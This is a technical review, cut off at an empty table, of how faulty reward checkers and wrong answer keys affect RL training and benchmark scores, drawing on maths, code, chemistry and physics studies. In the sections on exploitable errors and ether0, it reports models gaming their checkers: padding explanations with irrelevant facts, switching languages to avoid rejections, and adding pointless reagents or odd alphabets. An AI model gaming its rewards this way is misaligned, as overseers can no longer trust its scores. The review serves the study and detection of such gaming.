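A model trained with a faulty checker learns partly from the checker's mistakes. The pattern of these mistakes matters more than their number. Random mistakes mostly slow training. If a wrong reference answer matches a mistake the model tends to make, training reinforces that mistake. A flaw in the checker that the model can trigger consistently can ruin a training run, even if the flaw rarely caused errors before training.

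Gupta and Joshi call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on another property of the response, such as its format. An exploitable error is a systematic false acceptance that the model can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. Nearly all the experiments that distinguish these types of error used mathematics, code or logic.

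### How one wrong verdict changes a group

GRPO compares each reward with the rest of its group. When a checker accepts two of eight answers, each accepted answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58.

Suppose both accepted answers are correct, but a stricter checker rejects one of them for an extra digit. The mean reward falls from 0.25 to 0.125 and the standard deviation from 0.433 to 0.331. The normalized reward rises to +2.65 for the answer that is still accepted and falls to −0.38 for the other, the same as for the six wrong answers, so training now makes a correct answer less likely.

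| Correct answers in the group | Checker's mistake | Each accepted answer | Each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | None | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 8 | Rejects one correct answer | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 1 of 8 | Rejects the correct answer | None accepted | 0 |
| 0 of 8 | Accepts one wrong answer | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 8 of 8 | Rejects one correct answer | +0.38 | −2.65 |

False acceptances do the most damage on hard questions. When all eight answers are wrong, a perfect checker gives the model nothing to learn from. A checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers will accept at least one of the eight 34% of the time. If it accepts only one, that answer gets the largest advantage possible in a group of eight.

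When Narayanan and colleagues trained ether0 on chemistry questions, they used groups of four to six responses per question. In up to 90% of groups, every response earned the same reward, which left the model little to learn from. They therefore kept a store of questions that had recently produced mixed rewards and drew part of each batch from it. In one comparison, the share of groups with mixed rewards stayed above 40% with the store and fell to nearly 20% without it. A question left the store once its responses all earned the same reward, so wrongly rejecting the only correct response in a group could remove a useful question.

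### The factor J

Over thousands of updates, random mistakes partly cancel out. To see what remains, suppose a checker accepts a share $f$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $m$ of correct ones. A correct answer then earns $1-m$ on average, and a wrong answer earns $f$. Because GRPO subtracts the group's mean, only the difference between the two matters:

$$J = (1-m) - f = 1 - f - m$$

A perfect checker has a $J$ of 1. A checker that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often has a $J$ of 0, and one that accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones has a negative $J$.

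Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. If the checker accepts a share $q$ of all answers, the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

A checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones has $J = 0.85$. On a question that the model gets right half the time, the gap is 1.70, compared with 2.00 for a perfect checker. On a question that the model gets right only 10% of the time, the gap is 2.49 instead of 3.33. The checker's errors therefore weaken the signal by 15% on the easier question and 25% on the harder one.

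Rad and colleagues then treat training as a competition between correct and wrong answers to the same question. If $p$ is the share of wrong answers, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards, $p$ changes over time at the rate

$$\dot{p} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction:

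- **J above zero:** wrong answers die out, more slowly when $J$ is small.
- **J equal to zero:** the model drifts without improving.
- **J below zero:** wrong answers multiply until they take over.

Above zero, random errors should affect how fast the model learns but not where learning ends. Progress can become very slow near the end, though. With no false rejections, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to the inverse square of training time, so cutting it from 1% to 0.1% takes about 3.2 times as much training in total. With some false rejections, it takes about ten times as much, because a rare wrong answer stands out in a group where the checker accepts everything else, but not in one where the checker has also rejected some correct answers.

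The theory assumes that the model sometimes finds the correct answer. If it never does, even a perfect checker can't help.

The chemistry results from VerifyBench imply a $J$ of about 0.57 for General-Verifier and 0.93 for the 8-billion-parameter xVerify. If their errors were random, both should eventually train a model equally well. But a mathematics training run using Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned checker, which has a $J$ of about 0.64 on the same test, failed after about 450 steps. $J$ can't predict such a failure because it measures errors on a fixed set of answers, not on those the model might learn to write.

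### Experiments with random flips

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs while they deliberately corrupted the verdicts. The model improved when $J$ was positive and got worse when $J$ was negative, as predicted.

Training lasted only two passes through the data, so slower learning also led to a worse result. Gupta and Joshi report that the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With $J$ at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. A developer with a fixed budget would see a similar loss, whatever the theory predicts for unlimited training.

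In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests that run the program and check its output. In the main experiment, they reversed every test result for a randomly chosen share of groups, choosing new groups each time. With no results reversed, the average score late in training was 0.890. It fell by less than one point with up to 20% of groups reversed, and by two points with 30%.

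Reversing every verdict in a group reverses the sign of every advantage in that group. If 20% of groups are reversed, 80% of the updates push in the right direction and 20% push equally hard in the wrong one, so the net signal is 60% of what it would be with correct verdicts.

The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The test had only 90 problems, and at 20% noise the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Reversing a whole group is also a mild form of noise. When the researchers instead reversed the results of 10% of individual programs, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for reversing 10% of groups and 0.900 with no noise. $J$ was 0.8 in both noisy runs, but with individual errors, a wrong program can rank above a correct one in the same group, and dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify the errors.

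Plesner and colleagues also ran a small test on GPQA, whose science questions include chemistry. After training on 250 questions, the model's best score rose from 54.0% to 60.0% with clean rewards, and to 60.3% with 30% of groups reversed. This is encouraging for chemistry, but the evidence is very weak because each setting had only one run and, with 198 test questions, the scores are uncertain by several points.

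Some models tolerate much less noise than others. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is still 0.4. In another study, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. That study used a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that training with such a penalty settles at a level that depends on $J$, so more training may not make up the loss.

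### Wrong references that match the model's own mistakes

A wrong reference answer causes the same grading error every time the question comes up. Suppose the ethanol question has the faulty key of 16.9 and 39.4 torr, which comes from mistaking 0.300 for the vapour fraction. If three of eight responses make this mistake, each gets +1.29 and the other five get −0.77, including the correct ones. These scores make the mistake more common the next time the question appears.

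If the stored answer contains a scanning error that no response reproduces, such as 80.0 and 26.3 torr, all eight responses earn zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

The formula for $J$ covers both cases if we apply it to one question at a time. The checker rejects every correct answer, so $m = 1$. It accepts the share $s$ of wrong answers that match the wrong reference, so $f = s$:

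$$J = 1 - s - 1 = -s$$

When a reference answer is wrong, $J$ for that question is zero if the model never produces the same wrong answer, but negative if it does, and training then pushes the model towards the mistake. Averaging $J$ over a dataset can hide these questions. If 10% of references are wrong, 40% of the model's wrong answers to those questions match them, and checking is otherwise perfect, the average $J$ is still 0.86.

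Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested this kind of error on mathematics. They started from a dataset that other researchers had filled with supposedly wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They checked 20 of these by hand and found that eight were correct. Some questions had several right answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent form of the right answer. They used GPT-5 Pro, Math-Verify and a language-model judge to find such cases, and removed 16.4% of the data.

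They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 questions, all with wrong reference answers. The model scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. With several attempts per question, it solved fewer questions than before training, so it had lost some of its ability to find alternative solutions.

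The average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong references than with the correct ones, because the model already tended to give those wrong answers. A developer who compared the runs by reward alone would therefore have chosen the worse one.

#### Why the results don't conflict

Zhu and Kang call earlier claims of robustness invalid, and their evidence supports that for claims based on the contaminated dataset. It doesn't overturn the experiments with random flips, because the errors are different. If a random process flips one verdict in five, training still rewards the right answer to a question most of the time, but a wrong reference makes it reward a wrong answer consistently.

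The paper's title is too strong for realistic error rates. In the mathematics experiment, the average loss was 1.5 points with 10% wrong references and 9.8 points with 100%. The loss grew steadily with the error rate, and no level was safe. An answer key with 3% wrong references would probably lower scores by much less than the random variation between training runs, although the model could still learn those particular mistakes.

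Real answer keys can be much worse than that. Zhu and Kang also found errors in the reference queries for 372 of 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for turning plain questions into database queries. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected version. The errors were ordinary human mistakes, so the problem isn't limited to wrong answers that researchers chose to match a model's mistakes.

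The distinction matters for answer keys from textbooks and web pages because of which errors remain after filtering. Ma and colleagues used a filter that drops questions whose reference answer no model can match. The wrong references left after such a filter are mostly answers that models do produce.

Wrong references that no model reproduces can also harm training. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 800 mathematics questions and replaced some references with strings it was unlikely to write. Its average score was 44.5% with 10% of references replaced and 36.1% with half replaced. Replacing half the references effectively removes half the questions, which hurts when there are only 800. A set of several hundred thousand could probably spare more.

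### Errors a model can learn to exploit

To show that a model is exploiting a checker, researchers need to know the true reward for each response. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled study by Egashira and colleagues, who used arithmetic problems and built flaws into the checker. Each flaw made the checker accept wrong answers when the response had a particular feature. A model trained with a sound checker solved 85.6% of problems. One flaw reduced this to 0.6%, and another to 64.3%. The model never exploited a flaw that worked only half the time.

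The damage depended on how often the model already produced the feature and how much extra reward it brought. A trick that works half the time would lower the reward of a model that solves 80% of problems without it, but raise the reward of one that solves 10%. By this reasoning, exploiting checking errors adds the most reward on the hardest questions, where developers most want progress.

Models can also learn to avoid false rejections. In the same experiment, a model switched languages when the checker rejected answers in English, which avoided the rejections without improving the mathematics.

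*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations instead of final answers. The model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action, and name the facts that determined the result. There were only 124,416 possible situations, so a program could list every valid minimal reason and compute the true reward exactly.

Researchers trained a model with several faulty checkers and also scored each response with an exact checker to get its true score. One faulty checker tested whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to list nearly every fact, citing eight in one response when three decided the case. The faulty checker's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. When the model was trained with the exact checker, the true score rose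 to an average of 0.871.

A chemistry rubric could have the same flaw. If it awards a point for every relevant influence on a reaction and never deducts points, a model can earn points by naming steric effects, charge, solvent and temperature every time, without deciding which one matters.

Another checker scored only the model's decision, not its reasons. The model nearly always got the decision right, so 137 of 150 training steps gave it nothing to learn from, and its reasons didn't improve. This bears on the premise that right answers show right reasoning, because once a model can answer correctly, a checker that scores only answers can no longer improve its reasoning.

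On a multiple-choice question with four options, a checker meant to reward sound reasoning will accept 25% of random guesses, so $J$ is at most 0.75. For a question whose answer is "up", "down" or "no change", the limit is 0.67. A model whose reasoning succeeds less often than chance would also score higher by guessing.

#### How often it happens without a planted flaw

Unintended flaws in a checker can also derail training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model-based judge gave yes-or-no verdicts on mathematics, and five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into responses without a solution. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with model-based judges. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, rewards kept rising while the true score fell. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct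 results, so a low false rejection rate did not prevent this decline.

Models don't always learn to exploit checking errors. In a coding study that Gupta and Joshi cite, incomplete tests inflated the training reward by about eight points, but performance on other problems hardly changed, and the model didn't exploit the gaps in the tests over 800 steps. In another coding study, EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, models learned to exploit flawed tests very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for flaws. These models may have been too weak to find the gaps, so a stronger model might behave differently.

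### Loopholes in ether0's chemistry rewards

Narayanan and colleagues give the clearest account of a model exploiting the checker in chemistry. Many of their questions accept any molecule that meets conditions such as a given formula or higher solubility, but a molecule can meet these conditions without being sensible. To use up oxygen atoms, the model inserted peroxide groups, which contain two oxygens bonded to each other and are often unstable. To raise solubility, it added hydrazine groups, which chemists usually avoid in drugs.

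The researchers tried hand-written rules, trained models and a drug-likeness score, but the model could get around each of them. They settled on a stricter test, in which a program splits each proposed molecule into its rings and into small neighbourhoods, each with one atom and everything within two bonds of it. The program accepts the molecule only if every piece occurs in a large collection of molecules that they had filtered to keep those that chemists had probably made.

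This test closes many loopholes but rejects any molecule with a new ring system, even a good one. Narayanan and colleagues call it relatively conservative. They report neither its false acceptance rate nor its false rejection rate, so nobody can compute its $J$.

Even with the test in place, the model used too many nitro groups, which are common in chemistry but often undesirable in drugs. The researchers removed such answers from most of the open-ended tasks before the last round of training. During the final 50 steps, they also gave a bonus to correct molecules without these groups. This treats nitro groups as a matter of taste rather than correctness, which seems right because a molecule with one can still satisfy the question as asked.

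The synthesis task had a different weakness. The podcast Latent Space interviewed Andrew White, one of the two researchers who supervised the project. According to the episode notes, the model started adding nitrogen gas to its recipes. Anyone can buy nitrogen, and it takes no part in the reaction. The model then turned to acid-base reactions that moved a single atom. White eventually built what the notes call a "ridiculous catalog" of purchasable compounds to fix the problem.

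Most of these answers passed because the rules left out something chemists take for granted, such as that every ingredient should serve a purpose. Better matching wouldn't have caught them. The researchers found the gaps by reading what the model wrote, and each fix led to a new workaround.

The model's reasoning also deteriorated as training went on, with more invented chemicals, nonsense formatting and characters from other alphabets, none of which affected the reward. Before a later stage, the researchers used a language model to filter out bad reasoning, which also raised test scores by a few points. After this filter removed Arabic characters, the model began to use Cyrillic ones, so the researchers added a rule that detected other alphabets.

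Despite its flawed rewards, ether0 outperformed the general models of its time and the human chemists on the open-ended tasks. Such rewards can evidently train a useful chemistry model if researchers keep inspecting its answers. The paper doesn't show how much better the model would have been with sound rewards from the start.

### Correcting the answer key

The clearest test of relabelling comes from medicine. MedCalc-Bench asks models to compute medical scores from patient notes. As in a chemistry calculation, the model has to find the right quantities, choose a formula and apply it. The benchmark's makers used GPT-4 to extract the quantities and scripts to compute the answers. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at least 27% of the test answers are wrong or impossible to compute from the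 notes. In one case GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin, and one script counted the same observation twice.

Ye and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute each answer five times with web search and a code tool, without seeing the original. They generally kept a new answer if at least four runs agreed on it. If the notes lacked the information needed, the model could answer that the score couldn't be computed.

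Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed cases themselves. Their answers agreed with the recomputed ones 74% of the time and with the originals 20% of the time. The recomputed answers are clearly better, but still wrong in about a quarter of these cases if the physicians are right.

Finally, the researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-8B that differed only in the reference answers:

| Test | Trained on original answers | Trained on recomputed answers | Difference |
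|---|---|---|---|
| 50 disputed cases, physicians' answers | 38.4% | 51.9% | 13.5 points |
| 887 test cases, recomputed answers | 62.6% | 71.4% | 8.7 points |

Both copies scored 28% on the disputed cases before training, so even the faulty answers taught the model something.

Neither difference is a fair estimate of the typical gain. The 50 cases are those on which the two keys disagreed most, and a sample that small leaves each score uncertain by many points. The published confidence interval of 10.6 to 16.6 apparently reflects variation between checkpoints late in training, not the small number of cases. The larger test uses answers from the same procedure that produced the better training data, which favours the copy trained on that data. Part of the gain could also come from learning when to abstain, because only the recomputed answers allowed abstaining. On three related test sets,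 the advantage was about one point.

Still, correcting the answer key worked better than any change to the training algorithm in Zhu and Kang's experiments. The main danger is again that the runs make the same mistake.

Yang and colleagues tried to correct references during training, using the model's own answers. After an initial phase, their method replaces a reference with the model's most common answer if that answer is becoming more frequent and was also the most common in earlier rounds. The method works because learning from correct references carries over to questions whose references are wrong. In the run where half of the references were replaced by strings, it raised the average score from 36.1% to 44.9%.

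I would be wary of this method for chemistry.

During training, a model can become steadily more likely to use a familiar method where it doesn't apply. In Ran and colleagues' problem on effective gravity, for example, the most common answer was wrong, so a rule that treats the most common answer as correct would replace a correct reference answer with a wrong one.

### A second checker for rejected answers

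Repairing false rejections brings smaller gains. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, a method by Xu and colleagues, who found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected mathematics answers were correct. TinyV uses a small language model to recheck each answer that the rules reject. Using it raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. In other studies, a similar arrangement added 2.3 points, and replacing Math-Verify with the far more accurate xVerify added only 0.8.

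The small gains fit the theory, because false rejections mostly slow learning and models learn to write answers in the form the checker accepts. Chemistry might gain more, since rule-based checkers reject more correct answers there than in mathematics, but nobody has measured whether it does.

A second checker can only accept more answers, so it can introduce exploitable errors that the rules didn't have. Xu and colleagues didn't report TinyV's false acceptance rate. For chemistry, a program that converts names into structures would be a safer second check than a language model, because persuasive text has no effect on it.

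### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows $f$ and $m$, a formula can remove the average effect of random errors. The corrected reward is

$$r' = \frac{r - f}{1 - f - m}$$

With $f = 0.05$ and $m = 0.10$, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.12 and a rejected one gets −0.06. The average reward is then 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Dividing by a small $J$ magnifies chance variation in the reward. GRPO's normalisation would also cancel the correction, so the published methods apply the correction after normalising.

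With real checkers, Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points from one correction method and up to 6.7 from another. Zhu and Kang gave one such method the true rate of wrong reference answers in their data, but it did not consistently improve results. An average rate doesn't identify which questions have wrong references, and on those questions training rewards wrong answers.

### Auditing before and during training

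Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether an audit done before training could predict failures. They gave each checker pairs of explanations and counted how often it preferred the worse one. The checker that ignored irrelevant facts preferred the worse explanation 21% of the time, and the one that looked only at decisions did no better than chance. Combined with a short trial run and a record of whether the checker scored too high or too low, these results predicted the kind of failure but didn't reliably predict the size of the damage.

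A chemist could build a similar test from correct answers, common mistakes and padded explanations. But a test with prepared answers covers only the tricks its designers think of, so developers also need to examine what the model writes during training. The simplest way is to have an expert grade 100 accepted responses at regular intervals. If the share of wrong ones rises from 5% to 20%, the sample will almost certainly show it, even though the reward curve looks normal.

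Two fixes for checking errors have worked only partly. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a trusted checker on every tenth step meant that training was delayed rather than stuck at a plateau, but preventing collapse required the trusted checker on every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the feature that had earned it false rewards. Another team retrained its judges on weaknesses that a search had found, which prevented all eight collapses in its experiments, but a new search found inputs that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

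### Mostly mathematics, code and Qwen

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family. Most of the tasks are mathematical, and few of the models have more than 32 billion parameters.

A Qwen model's improvement on an old mathematics test is poor evidence that a checker is good enough. Training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a popular mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers still disagree about the cause.

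The exceptions add only a little evidence. Ether0 is a Mistral model trained on chemistry, but its developers didn't run a controlled comparison of sound and faulty rewards. The database experiment included large models from other families, but its questions have little in common with chemistry or economics.

For chemistry, the biggest unknown is how often wrong reference answers in textbook collections match mistakes that models make. A misread digit and a misapplied gas law count equally in an error rate, but training is likely to reinforce only the misapplied law, because a model can make the same mistake and be rewarded for it. False rejections may also matter more than in mathematics if a checker consistently rejects one type of correct answer, such as chemical names that differ from the stored one.

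None of these experiments measured how errors in the answer key or the checker affect training in economics. Many economics keys may contain the most harmful kind of error, because keys and solvers both often leave out conditions. If the key gives a consumer's demand as $1/p^2$ and omits the budget limit, a checker that strictly compares formulas will reward answers that also omit the limit and reject correct answers that include it, every time the question comes up.

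## What checking errors do to benchmark scores

Checking errors can distort comparisons between models. Two models that face the same error rates usually keep their order, but the gap between their scores shrinks. The order can change when a checker rejects one model's way of writing answers more often than another's, and wrong reference answers limit the score of even a perfect model. In recent audits of science benchmarks, correcting such errors raised the scores of leading models by 4 to more than 80 points.

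### From true accuracy to measured score

Suppose a model answers a share $a$ of the questions correctly. If the checker rejects a share $m$ of its correct answers and accepts a share $f$ of its wrong ones, the measured score is

$$S = a(1-m) + (1-a)f$$

Suppose a checker accepts 2% of wrong answers from each of two models. Model A is right more often, but it writes its answers in full sentences with extra digits, and the checker rejects 10% of its correct ones. Model B writes bare numbers, and the checker rejects none of its correct answers.

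| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Correct answers rejected | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 2% | 2% |
| Measured score | 81.2% | 80.4% |

Model A's ten-point lead has shrunk to less than one point. On a benchmark of 500 questions, chance alone could easily produce a difference that small. If the checker rejected 11% of Model A's correct answers, Model B would score higher.

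If the checker's error rates are the same for both models, the formula simplifies to $S = f + Ja$, where $J = 1 - f - m$ is the same factor that determines the direction of training. The measured gap is then $J$ times the true gap. With 10% false rejections and 2% false acceptances for both models, the ten-point lead would shrink to 8.8 points, and the better model would still rank first. A developer who knew both rates could recover the true accuracy as $(S-f)/J$.

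False acceptances raise the scores of weak models most. A checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers adds 4.5 points to the score of a model that is right 10% of the time, but only half a point to the score of one that is right 90% of the time. False rejections lower the scores of strong models most, because strong models give more correct answers that can be rejected.

### The ceiling set by wrong references

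The formula treats an answer as correct if it matches the reference, so wrong references need a separate term. Suppose a share $w$ of the references is wrong, and the model gives the same wrong answer as the key on a share $r$ of those questions. If $a$ is now its accuracy on the sound questions and the checker makes no mistakes,

$$S = (1-w)a + wr$$

With 18% of the answer key wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 82%. A model that is right on 95% of the questions with correct keys, and gives the key's wrong answer on 30% of the others, scores 83.3%, which is higher than the perfect model. If the checker also rejects 10% of answers that match the key and accepts 2% of those that don't, the perfect model's score falls to 74%.

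A model might repeat the answer key's mistakes because both reflect a common misconception or because the answers were in its training data. On multiple-choice questions, it may also pick the option nearest to its own result, as Ran and colleagues found. A very high score can therefore be a warning sign. To score 90% on a benchmark where 18% of the reference answers are wrong, a model would have to match at least 44% of those wrong answers.

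### How wrong answers got into Humanity's Last Exam

The 18% in this example comes from a real dispute about one of the best-known benchmarks, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which has 2,500 difficult questions written by nearly 1,000 experts. The exam's organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, also published a journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), in which chemistry makes up 7% of the questions and GPT-5 scores 25.3%. OpenAI's o3-mini grades the answers, with instructions to allow "a small margin of error" on numerical problems but no definition of "small".

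Phan and colleagues kept the exam hard by accepting only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. If a question had an exact answer, every model tested had to get it wrong. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 of the resulting questions went on to human review.

Ma and colleagues dropped questions whose reference answer no attempt matched, whereas this filter kept them. It removes easy questions with correct reference answers but keeps nearly all questions with wrong ones, because models rarely give that particular wrong answer. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong reference answers. Almost all of those 2,100 would pass, and they would make up about 16% of the 13,000 that remained. The true share is harder to calculate because contributors may have tried several versions of one question, but a small error rate among submissions can clearly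 become a large one in the exam.

Human review could have removed these questions, but reviewers didn't have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes, and few graduate-level chemistry problems can be solved that quickly. After the release, the organisers invited the public to report errors and recruited students to solve a sample of the questions in full.

### Four error rates for one exam

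FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam in July 2025. The audit combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the answers to text-only questions in the two subjects. It also released a vetted set of 149 questions.

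Phan and colleagues had already audited samples of the whole exam before its release. They responded to FutureHouse with a further review of a biology, chemistry and health subset. The figures differ partly because they cover different questions and partly because the auditors used different rules:

| Estimate | Questions | What counts against a question |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | Text-only chemistry and biology | Published research conflicts with the answer |
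| 25% | A biology, chemistry and health subset | At least one expert reviewer disagrees |
| 18% | The same subset | Experts disagree after a review with several reviewers |
| 15.4% | A sample of 300 from the whole exam | Experts disagree after reviewers and question writers have discussed it |

None of these figures is for chemistry alone. The 15.4% comes from a second round of auditing, after the organisers had removed or revised the kinds of question that caused problems in the first. Because it is based on 300 questions, it has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

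Phan and colleagues describe their figures as rates of expert disagreement, not error, and defend the lower ones in three ways. A single reviewer may not know about a decades-old paper that supports the answer. Some answers come from a contributor's own experiments, so a literature search won't confirm them. And some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, even if it is imperfect.

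The point about single reviewers is convincing, and the difference between 25% and 18% shows how much it matters. Relying on unpublished experiments is harder to defend, because if other people can't confirm an answer, they can't tell whether a model that disagrees with it is wrong. The argument about plausible options applies only to multiple-choice questions, which make up 24% of the exam. The question writers who took part in the discussions also had a reason to defend their work, since accepted questions could earn them co-authorship and prizes of up to $5,000.

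A literature check can wrongly flag an answer when papers disagree only because they studied different conditions, and it will miss a wrong answer that no paper addresses. The true error rate for chemistry and biology is therefore uncertain, but even 15% is far larger than the differences between leading models. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were only 1.5 points apart on the original version of the exam.

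### Repairing the exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the whole exam. In the first stage, outside experts judged each question, its reference answer and its worked solution. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts weighed the evidence. Only 668 of the 2,500 questions passed unchanged.

The second stage covered mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Two teams of experts independently proposed repairs to each faulty question, and models generated others. A final group of experts chose among these repairs or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are marked uncertain because the experts couldn't establish whether they were valid.

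Many of the revised questions had a fault only in the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, so those numbers don't mean that three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

#### Chemistry and economics

Zhai and colleagues report chemistry results only for the questions that failed the first stage. They judged 73.3% of these questions and 67.3% of their answers valid, but 70.3% of the worked solutions invalid. If chemistry questions passed the first stage at the same rate as the whole exam, about 24% of all chemistry answers were wrong or uncertain. That is closer to FutureHouse's estimate than to the 18% that Phan and colleagues prefer, although an uncertain answer may still be right.

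About 70% of the faulty chemistry answers were incorrect rather than incomplete or badly formatted. More than half of the faults in the questions were errors of notation or terminology that changed the meaning. One question gave molecular masses for a protein complex that no combination of proteins and lipids could match. With corrected masses, three protein units and three lipids add up to 101,553 daltons, and the lipid's mass of 1,501 daltons fits cardiolipin, a lipid found in cell membranes. A program that tested whether the masses could add up would have caught the error.

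Economics is among the exam's fifty most common subjects, but Zhai and colleagues don't report on it separately. It presumably falls under humanities and social science, which the second stage didn't cover. In that category, fewer than 30% of the answers that failed the first stage were judged valid, and most of the rest were uncertain, so these results don't show how many economics answers are wrong.

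#### How the scores moved

The table gives scores on the text-only questions, first for the whole exam and then for those whose wording or answer changed:

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
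| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Across the full exam, the models' ranking stayed the same, but most of the gaps between their scores narrowed. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 to 4.9 points. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third to first. Chemistry scores rose clearly, but by less than physics and biology scores.

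The gains also show roughly what share of the questions changed. Gemini gained 7.8 points on the whole exam and 29.9 points on the changed questions. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up 26% of the exam. The other models' gains give similar percentages.

The repaired questions were easier for Grok, which scored 43% on them and, by subtraction, about 24% on the unchanged ones. This fits the explanation of how wrong keys got into the exam, since a fairly easy question could pass the difficulty filter if its reference answer was wrong. But the gap has other possible causes. Models helped propose the repairs, which may have favoured answers that models tend to give, and the unchanged questions include the uncertain ones, some of which probably have wrong keys.

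Wrong answer keys distort calibration error as well as accuracy. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Phan and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in each answer, and they treat high confidence in wrong answers as a sign of hallucination. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the repairs. Much of its apparent overconfidence on these questions was justified confidence in correct answers that had been scored against a wrong key.

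### Physicists regrade six benchmarks

Neither audit of the exam separates the checker's mistakes from those in the key. The closest study to do so is in physics. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had faculty members and graduate researchers examine six benchmarks, each person working in their own subfield. They assigned each case to one of three causes:

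- **Benchmark error:** the question or its reference answer is faulty.
- **Grader error:** the question and reference are sound, but the checker makes a false rejection.
- **Model error:** the question and reference are sound, and the model is wrong.

For four of the benchmarks, the physicists examined only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol, one of OpenAI's leading models, had failed. They found very few real mistakes:

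| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 143 | 95 | 12 |

The other two benchmarks, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, contain research-level questions. For these, the physicists examined questions whether or not the model had failed them, and found 51 faulty questions and seven model errors. The six benchmarks together have 308 cases, of which 63% were benchmark errors, 31% grader errors and 6% model errors. This total is harder to interpret than the total for the first four because it combines cases selected under different rules.

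Ansari and colleagues then removed or repaired the faulty questions and regraded the answers with a model-based checker. The scores are averages over four attempts, except for the original CritPt scores, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis averaged over five:

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | GPT-5.6-Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
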